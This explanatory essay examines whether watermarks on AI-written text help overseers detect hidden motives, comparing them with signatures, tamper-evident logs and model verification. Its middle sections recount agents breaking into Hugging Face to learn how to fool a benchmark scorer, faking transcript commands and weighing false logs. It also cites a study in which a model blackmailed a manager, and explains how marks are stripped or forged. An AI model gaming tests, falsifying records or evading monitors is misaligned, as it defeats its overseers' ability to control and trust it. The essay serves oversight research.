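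A watermark might still help to check whether such a filter worked. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, asked how one developer could tell whether another had trained a model on its outputs. A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the word preferences that the key created, so its own output can contain a faint trace of the watermark. An auditor with the key could look for this trace in a new model's output. However, the paper was mainly about intellectual property, and filtering training data by watermark to make models safer seems to be untested.

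### Warning readers about persuasive text

Filan suggested one more use when he asked what he might be missing. AI systems might become so good at manipulation that people would rather not read their text, and people might not notice this until it was too late. If a browser or email program tested each text for a watermark before displaying it, readers could decide whether to read it.

This needs a mark reader that runs almost everywhere, which makes it hard to keep from attackers. Aaronson told Axios that OpenAI had been wary of offering even a simple web page for checking text, because an attacker might also use it. The attacker could keep changing a message until the test came out negative. Google and Anthropic have also limited access to their mark readers. The check would also need to work on very short texts, since a persuasive comment may be only 40 words long. A social network could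 do this better than an individual reader because it could test 20 comments from the same account together.

A watermark is also the same on a manipulative message as on a delivery notice. If agents wrote half of a company's email, half of all messages would carry the warning, and employees would probably stop paying attention to it. The warning may be more useful where readers expect to hear from people, such as in a discussion before an election. No public trial seems to have tested text watermarks there either.

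### The cost to safety research

In 2023, Filan thought watermarks were probably overrated, because people mostly want to know whether the supposed author stands behind a text, which a digital signature can show. His more serious objection was that a secure watermark could hinder research that makes AI safer.

Anyone who can see enough of a model's internal workings can avoid its watermark. A researcher who receives the model's probabilities for "overcast" and "grey" can ignore the provider's sampler and pick the word with their own random number. The text will be just as good and carry no mark. Somebody with the model's parameters can calculate the probabilities directly, and Filan thought that the values in the model's last layer might be enough too. A provider that wants a reliable watermark must therefore restrict access to all of these, and Filan judged that the benefit did not justify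 the loss to research.

This objection matters especially for hidden motives, because research that might uncover them often needs this kind of access. Aaronson's 2022 lecture describes an experiment by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt on a model prompted to give false answers. They examined its inner layers and found a representation of the true answer, which the model then overrode in its output. A watermark on the false answers would have shown only which model wrote them. If protecting the watermark prevented work like this, overseers would give up a way to look for deception in exchange for a way to identify a text's source.

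One of two possible replies that Filan himself offered is that some of this information may be too dangerous to release anyway, for example because people could use a model's parameters to train a harmful version. I don't think restrictions that a company would impose without the watermark count against it, and leading developers already keep the parameters of their best models secret for security and commercial reasons.

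The other reply is to build the watermark into the model's parameters, so that it would remain when outsiders ran the model. Filan had seen a paper that claimed to do this and said the method would ease his concerns if it worked. Aaronson had called it an open problem to hide a watermark in public parameters so that nobody could remove it without retraining the model from scratch.

A provider could also give full access to a limited group of researchers. A few hundred people who can produce unmarked text would hardly affect the tracing of scams or runaway agents. Students and independent researchers outside this group would still lack full access, and Filan's objection mainly concerns them.

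Anthropic's practice suggests that the conflict can be milder than he feared, at least for limited kinds of access. On six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, users can change settings that control how the sampler picks words, but Anthropic warns that the text may not reliably carry the watermark if they do.

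## The objection that a mark does not reveal motives

Watermarks appeal as a safeguard largely because the sampler adds them, so the agent cannot choose whether its text is marked. The main objection is that if the sampler marks everything an agent writes, it marks honest and deceptive texts alike, so finding the mark cannot help anyone tell them apart.

### The likelihood ratio

The strength of this objection can be calculated. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suspicion by this ratio:

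odds after the test = odds before the test × P(mark found | hidden motive) / P(mark found | no hidden motive)

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing manager thinks there is a 1% chance that a hidden motive has slanted the Friday summary, which means odds of 1 to 99. If the summary is 200 tokens long, OpenAI's reader would find a mark in about 80% of fair summaries and in about 80% of slanted ones. The ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 99. The same thing happens with 10,000 summaries, of which 100 are slanted:

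| | Reader reports a mark | Reader reports no mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted summaries | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fair summaries | 7,920 | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| Share that are slanted | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A better watermark detector would not help identify the slanted summaries. If it found every mark, all 10,000 summaries would test positive, and 1% of them would still be slanted.

The argument depends on slanted texts giving the sampler as much free choice as fair ones. Suppose slanted summaries usually have 200 tokens and fair ones have 400, and the detection rate at 400 tokens is about 95%. A detected mark would then lower the manager's suspicion from 1% to about 0.8%, and a missing one would raise it to about 3.9%. But she doesn't need a mark reader to see how long the summary is. If she compares it only with summaries of the same length, the ratio returns to 1.

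The argument also assumes that the agent does not try to affect whether its text is marked. If a hidden motive leads it to avoid marks, the ratio is no longer 1, so some people would watch for missing marks instead.

A mark can raise suspicion when the reader doesn't know which system wrote the text. Suppose a regulator collects emails from many companies. One AI model wrote 20% of them, and earlier tests showed that it slants 10% of its emails. Of the other emails, 1% are slanted. A randomly chosen email therefore has a 2.8% chance of being slanted. If a detector for the model's mark flags 80% of the model's emails and 1% of the others, a flagged email has about a 9.6% chance of being slanted.

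Here the mark only identifies the model. The 10% figure came from an earlier study of how the model behaves. A regulator who already knew that the model had written a particular email would learn nothing more about the email's slant from the mark. The mark and the motive are statistically independent given the system, the length of the text, and how much freedom the model had in wording it.

The purchasing manager is in that position, because she already knows that her firm's agent wrote the summary.

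### What the providers say a mark proves

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents its text mark as evidence of intent. Anthropic says a watermark can show only that Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point". On its help page, it calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and adds that someone may have changed the text after Claude processed it. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that the policy is narrower than suggested by press coverage that called it a milestone in AI transparency.

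OpenAI expresses similar reservations about textGrain. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*, the company describes the mark as a limited signal of its systems' role in creating a text. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, a Romanian report, adds that the mark does not establish who is responsible for a text. OpenAI also says that its image and audio checker does not identify who created something "or why it was created", and the same is true of a pattern in word choices.

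Translation shows that a watermark does not reveal the intentions behind a text. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries a watermark, because Claude chooses every word of it. If a swindler writes a fraudulent letter in Polish and Claude translates it accurately into English, the English letter carries a full watermark, although the deceit is entirely the swindler's. If the swindler writes the letter in English and Claude only corrects the punctuation, the letter is just as fraudulent but carries almost no watermark.

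An agent can also deceive without leaving much of a mark. The furniture maker's agent could build its summary from sentences copied from the suppliers' emails, choosing the ones that flatter Alder. The summary would be slanted, but it would carry hardly any mark because it consists of quotations.

Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) calls Claude's watermark a form of steganography, which means hiding information inside ordinary text. But the operator's sampler adds the watermark, using a key that the model doesn't have. If a model hid a message for another system, it would choose the message itself, and a watermark detector would not reveal it.

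### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies an internal-only research model as the main one involved. Investigators had to find out whose agents these were and what the agents were trying to achieve, so the incident shows what a mark could have added to each inquiry.

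Hugging Face shut the last agents out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the technical report it published in August. It found this out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

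A text mark might have shortened that week, though OpenAI did not yet use one. The sampler would have had to mark the output of an internal research model during a test, and Hugging Face would have had to collect text that the agents left behind and send it to the main AI companies. Much of that text was presumably code and short commands, which carry weak marks, but a mark reader can combine the evidence from many pieces. If the companies had cooperated quickly, a positive result could perhaps have identified OpenAI within a day or two.

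Hugging Face also had other clues. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, mention that some of the agents' requests came from an OpenAI server. When a server's address is available, it is a quicker lead than a mark. But other requests reached Hugging Face through a third company's systems, so their address would have pointed to that company, while a pattern in the wording would still have pointed to OpenAI.

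Establishing the agents' purpose took longer than identifying their owner. On July 29, more than a week after OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass a test called ExploitGym. In late August, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

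Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had two main sources. The first was over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself as it works towards its next step. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

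The agents' reasoning shows why they cared so much about the scorer. In ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by using one particular weakness in a program. By the benchmark's own estimate, 30% to 40% of its programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible, so they were not looking for a legitimate solution. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, and the flags alone would have earned a perfect score.

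The agents therefore carried out much of the attack because of a false belief, which nobody could have seen from the attack itself. Their reasoning also showed they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help their joint search for a way to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents.

A mark would not have helped to show the agents' motives. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal model, so they would probably all have written with the same key and left the same mark, even though they did not all have the same motives. One agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs that the test used as targets. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

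The investigators did rely heavily on another kind of provenance, tracing messages to the individual agents that wrote and read them. At first they weren't sure that a name on the message board always referred to the same agent, but a more complete set of transcripts convinced them that it usually did. A mark shared by all copies of a model could not have told 1,200 agents apart.

The agents' digital signatures had a similar limitation. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, several began signing important messages. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that published public keys, and 429 signed messages. A signature could show which agent had issued an instruction, but an agent could just as validly sign an instruction to continue the cheating.

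Some agents also tried to falsify the record that investigators would later use. At least 96 transcripts contained faked commands, although all the cases the investigators found were obvious small tests. Other agents considered writing an entire false log of their work. If their output had carried a mark, a false log would have carried it just as a true one would.

A mark could expose a forgery in one situation, when an agent invents text and presents it as the output of ordinary software. The invented text might carry the model's mark, and genuine software output would not, so the likelihood ratio would be well above 1. However, software output is often short and predictable, so the mark would often be too weak to find. A secure log outside the agent's reach would be more dependable.

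### Evidence that bears on motives

An observation is evidence of a motive if it is more likely when the agent has that motive than when it doesn't. The main places to look for such evidence are the agent's written reasoning, its internal workings and its behaviour in different situations.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much overseers can learn from agents' reasoning, which corrected the earlier account of the agents' purpose and revealed the mistaken belief behind it. But three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack.

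These AI readers made serious mistakes. In one transcript, an agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as harmless. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to check the account, it suggested that the first reader might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case in which an AI reader lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

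Reasoning is also useful only if the agent writes down what drives it. The agents at OpenAI tried hard to disguise their actions but apparently didn't try to disguise their reasoning. One of them wrote that its thoughts were not necessarily logged. The investigators don't know why so many agents ignored the risk that someone would read their reasoning. An agent that expected overseers to read its reasoning might write something more innocent.

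Researchers can look for signs of deception in the numbers that a model computes while it writes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple classifier on these internal values in an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the classifier caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

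With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio is 95. A positive result would raise a suspicion of 1% to about 49%, whereas detecting a watermark would leave it at 1%. That ratio is probably too high for an agent at work, because the false positive rate was measured on conversations unrelated to deception. If the classifier flagged 10% of honest texts about contracts and disputes, a positive result on such a text would raise the suspicion only to about 9%. The researchers judged the method not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

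The summary by the furniture maker's agent is a selection of true statements, so a classifier that has learned to recognise lies might not react to it. Such methods also require access to the model's internal values, which a customer using a commercial model usually doesn't have.

The purchasing manager needs no special access to compare how the agent treats the two suppliers. Suppose that each week a fair agent would forward Alder's quote before Birch's half the time, and an agent that favours Alder would do so 95% of the time. If Alder's quote goes first ten weeks in a row, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.5)^10, or about 613. Her suspicion that the agent favours Alder would rise from 1% to about 86%.

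This calculation treats the weeks as independent, but an innocent cause could affect all of them. For example, Alder might send its quotes earlier in the day. The manager could test this by giving the agent the same quotes with the suppliers' names swapped. If the agent now delays a quote labelled "Birch" that it hurried along when it was labelled "Alder", the timing of the quotes cannot be the cause.

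Tests like this can miss a motive if the agent recognises them. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the manager 55% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. An overseer who saw only the second group of runs would have judged the model much more favourably.

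After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could not run new comparisons on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope of the investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

### How provenance can help indirectly

Supporters of watermarks can accept that the likelihood ratio is 1 and still argue that a mark helps overseers find evidence of motives. The Hugging Face case gives this reply some support. Hugging Face could observe what the agents did on its systems, but OpenAI had the transcripts that showed why. Nobody could ask for them before learning whose agents these were. If a mark had revealed this several days sooner, the study of the agents' reasoning could have started sooner too.

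A mark could also help an investigator gather many texts by the same system. A slight preference for one supplier is hard to see in a single summary, but it may be clear across several hundred. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 business emails from different companies, and a particular model wrote 200 of them. A mark reader with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would select 168 emails, 160 of them from that model. The regulator could then check whether those emails consistently favour the same suppliers.

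This selection would not be representative, however, because a mark reader finds longer and more freely worded emails more easily. It would contain too many summaries and too few short reminders. The furniture maker's agent reminded Alder about a missing certificate but sent Birch no reminder. A mark reader might miss the email to Alder, and it can't detect that Birch never got one. The company's email records would show both the reminder to Alder and the lack of one to Birch.

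The other indirect benefit is that someone is accountable for the text. After OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, it gave outside investigators access to their transcripts. In its technical report, it set out plans to strengthen security, monitor its models' reasoning more closely and change how it trains them. An anonymous attacker would have had no reason to do any of this.

A mark provides only part of such accountability, because it identifies the company that provides the model. OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the agents itself, but in the furniture example, the provider, an employee or Alder could be responsible. The mark would be the same in all three cases, and Anthropic states that the mark doesn't change who is legally responsible for a text.

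This kind of indirect help is also mostly useful to outsiders. OpenAI did not need a watermark to know that it owned the agents in its own test environment, but it still did not respond adequately to what they were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

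## The view that a missing mark is the signal to watch

If every agent leaves a mark, an overseer learns nothing about motives by finding one. The third position is based on the possibility that an agent with something to hide will sometimes write without the mark.

If a company lets its agents write only through a sampler that adds a watermark, a long message with no mark needs an explanation. Another model may have written it, or somebody may have copied the model's parameters and run them on a different machine. Somebody with access to the model's code may have rewritten the sampler, an attack that *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) describes. Or the agent may have had its text reworded to remove the mark. An overseer would want to know about any of these, whatever the motive.

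Watching for a missing mark could help even with an AI that had copied itself to a rented server, where a watermark can't trace it. If the AI wrote to someone who expected a mark, that person could notice that the mark was missing.

If agents with hidden motives avoid marks, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. Suppose the detector finds no mark in 30% of their messages (an invented figure) and in 5% of other agents' messages. The ratio for a missing mark is then 0.30/0.05, or 6. If the furniture maker's purchasing manager had a suspicion of 1%, one missing mark would raise the odds from 1:99 to 6:99 and her suspicion to about 6%. Finding a mark would instead lower her suspicion to about 0.7%.

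OpenAI's reader misses 5% of marked 400-token passages, which limits how much one message with no detected mark can raise the manager's suspicion. Even if agents with hidden motives never left a mark, the ratio would be 0.99/0.05, or about 20, and the suspicion would rise only to about 17%. At 200 tokens, where the reader misses 20% of marked passages, the suspicion would stay below 5%.

The 30% is harder to defend, because it depends on what the agent is trying to do. The furniture maker's agent has no reason to avoid the mark, since a mark reader would give the same result for its slanted summary as for a fair one. An agent that emails outsiders under a false name has more reason to avoid it, because somebody might trace the emails. An agent that knows its overseers watch for missing marks has a reason to keep its mark, which would bring the 30% back towards 5%. It might even forge one,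 as researchers have done with watermarks they tested, according to Search Engine Journal. Watching for missing marks could still be a useful deterrent, since an agent that wants to avoid attention would have to write through the approved sampler, where its provider can keep a record.

### The open web and closed channels

Most unmarked text on the open web has an ordinary explanation. Suppose a forum has 1,000 long comments, of which people wrote 700, models with a watermark wrote 200, and models without one wrote 100. A mark reader that finds 95% of marks and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked comments will report no mark in about 802 comments. People wrote 693 of these. Text from models without a watermark is 10% of all the comments and about 12% of those 802, so the test barely narrows the search. Picking out that 12% would take an AI-text detector, which makes errors of its own.

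Even then, unmarked machine text on a forum is not a sign of a hidden motive. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* predicts that companies outside the EU's jurisdiction will keep offering models without a watermark, and people can run open-weight models on their own computers. *Position* (2025), a paper about the incentives for watermarking, argues that watermarks can push users towards models without them.

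In a closed channel, every message should come from an authorised system that marks its text. The messages that a company's agents send each other could form such a channel. The furniture maker's outgoing email could too, if its clerks write from a different address. Since no person should be writing in the channel, nobody has to ask whether a person wrote an unmarked message.

Watching for missing marks in a closed channel works only if the model marks its text reliably. *Watermarks Without Verification* describes Claude's watermark as on by default, with no way for users to turn it off. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI leaves the mark off by default for customers who connect their own software to its models, though they can turn it on for some models.

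### Innocent reasons for a missing mark

Anthropic warns that text without a detectable mark may still come from Claude, and its help page lists several reasons. Someone who runs a closed channel can do something about each of them:

| Innocent reason for a missing mark | What the operator can do |
|---|---|
| The model wrote the text before it supported marking | Allow only models that mark their text |
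| Somebody changed the sampler settings on one of six older models | Fix the settings in the company's software |
| The platform or feature does not support the mark | Test it with sample texts first |
| The passage is very short | Test several messages together |
| Somebody heavily edited, paraphrased or translated the text, or mixed it into other writing | Test the text as it leaves the model |

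The sampler settings (temperature, top_p and top_k) control how readily the sampler picks less likely words. A technician who lowers the temperature to make an agent's answers more consistent might unknowingly weaken the watermark.

Code and lightly proofread text carry only a weak watermark under any settings, as Anthropic explains. An operator who has the model's probabilities can calculate how strong the watermark should be in each message. Suppose a 400-token message has 390 forced tokens and ten choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey". Under Aaronson's rule, the watermark would raise the expected score from 400 to about 404, while chance alone moves the score by about 20 either way. The detector should label this message inconclusive rather than unmarked. Otherwise, predictable messages would end up on the list of suspicious ones.

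OpenAI is similarly cautious about its public image checker. If the checker finds no metadata or watermark, the result is inconclusive as to whether OpenAI's tools made the image. The checker has to handle images from anywhere. The operator of a closed channel knows more about what it is testing and can reasonably conclude more from a missing mark, but only after ruling out the explanations in the table.

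### One unmarked account among 500

A single missing mark is weak evidence, but testing many messages from the same account can overcome this. Suppose a company runs 500 agents, each with its own account that sends 20 messages of 400 tokens. One account's messages are all unmarked because somebody has connected it to a different model. The mark reader detects the mark in 95% of marked messages and wrongly reports a mark in 1% of unmarked ones.

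If the company judges each message separately, it gets about 20 "no mark" results from the unmarked account and about 499 from the 9,980 marked messages the other accounts sent. Only about 4% of the "no mark" results come from the account it is looking for.

The company could instead investigate an account only when at least 10 of its 20 messages lack a mark. An ordinary account has one miss on average. If misses are independent, the probability of ten or more is

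P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k), summed from k = 10 to 20,

which is about 1.1 × 10^−8. The company would wrongly flag an ordinary account about once in a hundred million, and it would almost certainly catch the unmarked one. Even a threshold of five missing marks would flag only about one of the 499 ordinary accounts by chance.

But misses are not independent, because messages from the same account tend to resemble each other. An agent that writes mostly code will have a weak mark in most of its messages. Suppose ten of the ordinary accounts write mostly code, and the reader finds the mark in only half of their messages. That rate is plausible because Sander and colleagues detected about half of marked Python solutions, although they used shorter texts and a stricter threshold. Each of these accounts then has a 59% chance of reaching ten missing marks. The company would flag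 about six of them along with the unmarked account, so about six of its seven flags would be wrong.

This would not show up in the average detection rate, which would still be 95% across the ordinary accounts if the reader found about 96% of the marks in the other 489. An agent that writes recipes could cause the same problem, since Cybernews reports that OpenAI's detection rate is also much lower for recipes.

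A single innocent cause can also remove all 20 marks at once, such as a technician changing the settings on an older model. Twenty missing marks are then strong evidence that the account is unmarked, but no better evidence of the reason than one missing mark would be.

The company can reduce the problem by comparing each account with others that do similar work, or with its own past. If the reader usually finds a mark in half of an account's coding messages, the chance of finding none in 20 is about one in a million, again assuming that the remaining misses are independent. A sudden drop to zero would be worth investigating, but ten missing marks out of 20 would be normal for that account.

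An agent that writes almost everything through the approved sampler can still escape detection. An ordinary account has a 64% chance of at least one missing mark in 20 messages, so one unmarked message doesn't stand out. Even if the agent sent five unmarked messages out of 20, the rule that requires ten missing marks would flag it only about six times in 10,000.

An agent with a hidden motive may need only one message. The furniture maker's agent could write 19 routine emails itself and have an outside chatbot write one that falsely tells Birch the deadline has moved to Monday. If that email is only a line long, no mark reader could test it, and the EU's code of practice doesn't require a mark on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens.

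### Signatures and logs

A digital signature works equally well on one line and on 400 tokens of code. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, cites the US standard for digital signatures. According to the standard, signatures authenticate where data came from and support "non-repudiation", meaning that the key holder cannot easily deny having signed. If an agent makes an unauthorised purchase, investigators can use the signatures to find the credential that allowed it, then follow the chain of delegation back to the person responsible.

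In a closed channel, the mail server can reject any message without a valid signature. The manager doesn't need to set a threshold or wait for 20 messages. In the example with 500 accounts, ordinary messages produced about 499 false alarms when the company judged each message on its own. Working signature software should produce almost none.

However, a signature can't show which tools somebody used to write a text, as a commenter on *Watermarking considered overrated?* notes. If the furniture maker's agent pastes a paragraph from an outside chatbot into an email and signs it, the signature is valid, but that paragraph lacks the watermark, which gives the manager information that the signature doesn't.

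A model's operator could close this gap by having the model's server sign each output as it leaves the sampler, with a key that the agent can't use. The mail server would then accept only text with that signature. Many existing credentials have a different purpose. For example, *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, describes credentials that bind an agent to its owner.

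The operator could also store every output and look up each outgoing email in the log. The 10,000 messages in the example contain 4 million tokens, or roughly 16 megabytes of English text, which a company could easily store. A lookup finds short messages and code as easily as long prose. If a clerk changes a few words, the software can still find the original and show the differences.

A log is useful only if the agent can't rewrite it. Software can make changes visible by calculating a short code, called a digest, from the contents of each entry and storing it in the next one. If anyone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the stored one. *Mandato* (2026) combines such a chain of entries with signed mandates that set out what an agent may do. The furniture maker might sign a mandate that allows its agent to request quotes but not to place orders. Software outside the agent would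 then enforce the mandate whether or not the agent cooperated.

Between companies, each side may distrust the other's log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each participant signs the record of what its own agents did. The signature doesn't prove that the action took place, but the participant can't later deny having vouched for the record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. If the furniture maker's log contains a reminder to Birch and Birch's server has no receipt for one, the manager knows one record is wrong. A watermark couldn't help here, because if the message never arrived, there is no text to test.

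These records cover only what passes through them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes an identity system for agents in China, acknowledges that tracing harm outside the system's signed interactions requires conventional evidence. If the furniture maker's agent could make phone calls, it could warn Alder about a rival offer without sending an email.

### Checking that a declared model wrote a text

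A signature from a model server is only as trustworthy as the server. The provider might run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or an intruder might have replaced the model. Researchers have developed ways to check whether the advertised model produced a text.

The method of Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, closely resembles a watermark. The provider and the verifier share a seed, the number from which software generates all its random choices. At each position, the sampler adds a random number to the model's score for every token and picks the token with the highest total. This is Aaronson's rule in logarithms, where a token with probability p and random number r gets the total

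ln p − ln(−ln r).

In the earlier weather example, r = 0.5 for "overcast" and r = 0.9 for "grey". "Overcast" gets a total of 0.14 and "grey" gets 0.64, so the sampler should write "grey". The verifier runs the same calculation on a trusted copy of the model. It records a difference of 0 if the provider's text also contains "grey", and 0.50 if it contains "overcast". A high average difference over many tokens indicates that something other than the declared model and settings produced the text.

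A mark reader, which has only the text and the key, can tell that "grey" had a high keyed number. The verifier also has the prompt and the model, so it can predict the exact word. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, it predicted over 98% of an honest provider's tokens. The rest differed because computers round slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order, which occasionally changes a word. One wrong prediction therefore does not prove that a provider is dishonest.

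Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Their method could almost perfectly distinguish the genuine model from a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter, using 300 tokens of output. It also detected a wrong seed, probably their closest test to text from an unapproved source, within about 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes often took thousands of tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still writes over 95% of the same words. When the provider and the verifier used different hardware, the basic method sometimes missed the smallest changes.

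Other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its words. They need less text, and a version by Karvonen and colleagues recognised the compressed model from two tokens. But they show only that the declared model could have processed the text. A dishonest provider could write anything, run it through the right model, and hand over valid internal values. The method with the shared seed is therefore better for an overseer who worries that somebody has replaced an agent's words.

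*EigenAI* (2026) removes the rounding differences, so an honest rerun gives exactly the same output and a simple comparison can settle a dispute. Another approach lets the provider prove the calculation cryptographically, so the verifier doesn't need to rerun the model, but this has been extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 400-token email would take about 12 days.

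*Sable* (2026) is a newer system of this kind. Its proof covers a digest of the model's parameters, the sampler settings, the prompt, the output and a random number from the customer. It also covers the rule for when the model stops writing. Without that rule in the proof, a server could cut "Birch can deliver in May if we order today" after "May" and still prove that the model had written every word.

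Most customers can't run these checks alone on a model like Claude, because they have neither its parameters nor the seed. Some methods need only the provider's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) statistically compares those answers with a trusted copy's, but it is designed for open-weight models. A dishonest provider may also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method works reliably and universally against a determined provider. It considers trusted hardware the most robust option. These chips have a protected area that can certify which program is running, but the provider has to install them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to verify which model is running from the summaries of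 its reasoning that customers can see.

A watermark could help such a customer if the substitute model came from another company, because its text would lack the expected mark. The watermark would not reveal that the provider had switched to a cheaper model of its own if both models used the same key.

The furniture maker's agent would pass all of these checks, because the declared model did write the slanted summary. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes the point that signatures and logs can't prove in advance that an action will be correct or safe. It proposes that, before acting, an agent attach a proof that the action satisfies a formal rule. The furniture maker could write such a rule requiring the agent to forward every quote within an hour, which would stop one of its tricks. A rule against misleading omissions in a summary would be much harder to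 write.

### When a closed channel does not need the watermark

A company that runs its own model doesn't need the watermark if the server signs or logs every output, the agent can't access the key or the log, the channel accepts only signed or logged text, and the text arrives unchanged. Under those conditions, the company can detect an unapproved message immediately, even if it is a single line, and a watermark detector would mainly add false alarms.

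The furniture maker buys its model from a provider, so the firm can't sign text at the sampler. But its own software can record everything the provider's server returns and compare each outgoing email with that record. This would expose the email the outside chatbot wrote about the deadline. It would not show whether the provider had used the model it advertised. The firm would need the provider's help to check that.

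The watermark is more useful when people edit the agent's drafts. Edits can break the signature and keep the software from finding the draft in the log, but the watermark may survive them. It can also help with text copied from the channel to a website, where the signature is gone and outsiders can't see the log.

Checking for the watermark could also serve as a backup if an agent gains access to the signing key or the log. The agent could then sign a message from any model and add a false log entry to match, but it would still lack the watermark key, which the provider keeps. A long message with a valid signature, a matching log entry and no watermark would be a good reason to check who else can use the signing key.

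## Whether a mark can be made hard to remove

All three positions depend on what happens to a mark after the sampler writes it. Tracing a text to its provider works only if the mark survives until someone tests for it. Watching for missing marks produces false alarms if ordinary editing destroys marks, and it fails if an agent can forge one. Removal matters even to people who object that a mark doesn't reveal motives, because an agent that stripped its own mark would reveal something about its aims.

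### Detection after editing

OpenAI tested how well textGrain survives when synonyms replace some of the words, using 400-token English answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of everyday questions and answers from Reddit. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's watermark detector found the mark in about 92% of unedited answers, but in only 66% when 10% of the words were replaced and 17% when 25% were replaced.

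Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these figures on the deployed system. Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*, reports that researchers at Cornell University and the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava had just gained access and had not begun their evaluation. In the closest independent check, Sander and colleagues at Meta tested their own reconstruction of textGrain alongside Meta's rival scheme. They replaced words at random and had another language model rewrite whole answers.

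| Share of marked texts that the reader finds | OpenAI's textGrain, 400 tokens | Meta's version of textGrain, 200 tokens | TextSeal2, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| 10% of words replaced | 66% | 63% | 64% |
| 20% replaced | not reported | 24% | 27% |
| 25% replaced | 17% | not reported | not reported |
| Rewritten by another model | not reported | 5% | 6% |

Meta used a stricter false positive rate of 0.1% and shorter texts, so its marks were probably stronger than OpenAI's at first, but they faded at about the same speed.

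A few edits do so much damage because the keyed numbers at each position depend on the preceding tokens. Xiang Li, who co-wrote OpenAI's technical report, told Desmarais that changing one word can disrupt the signal at several positions. In Meta's tests, the numbers depend on the last three tokens, so a position keeps its signal only if its own token and the three before it all survive. If a share e of the tokens changes at random, the probability of this is about

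(1 − e)^4,

which is 66% when e is 10% and 32% when e is 25%.

This largely explains OpenAI's results. If a reader detects 92% of passages at a false positive rate of 1%, the average marked passage scores about 3.7 standard deviations above chance. Keeping 66% of that score leaves about 2.45, barely above the threshold of 2.33, so the reader should detect about 55% of passages. Keeping 32% leaves about 1.2, so it should detect about 13%. The measured detection rates of 66% and 17% are slightly higher, perhaps because OpenAI uses fewer preceding tokens or because some passages have much stronger marks than others.

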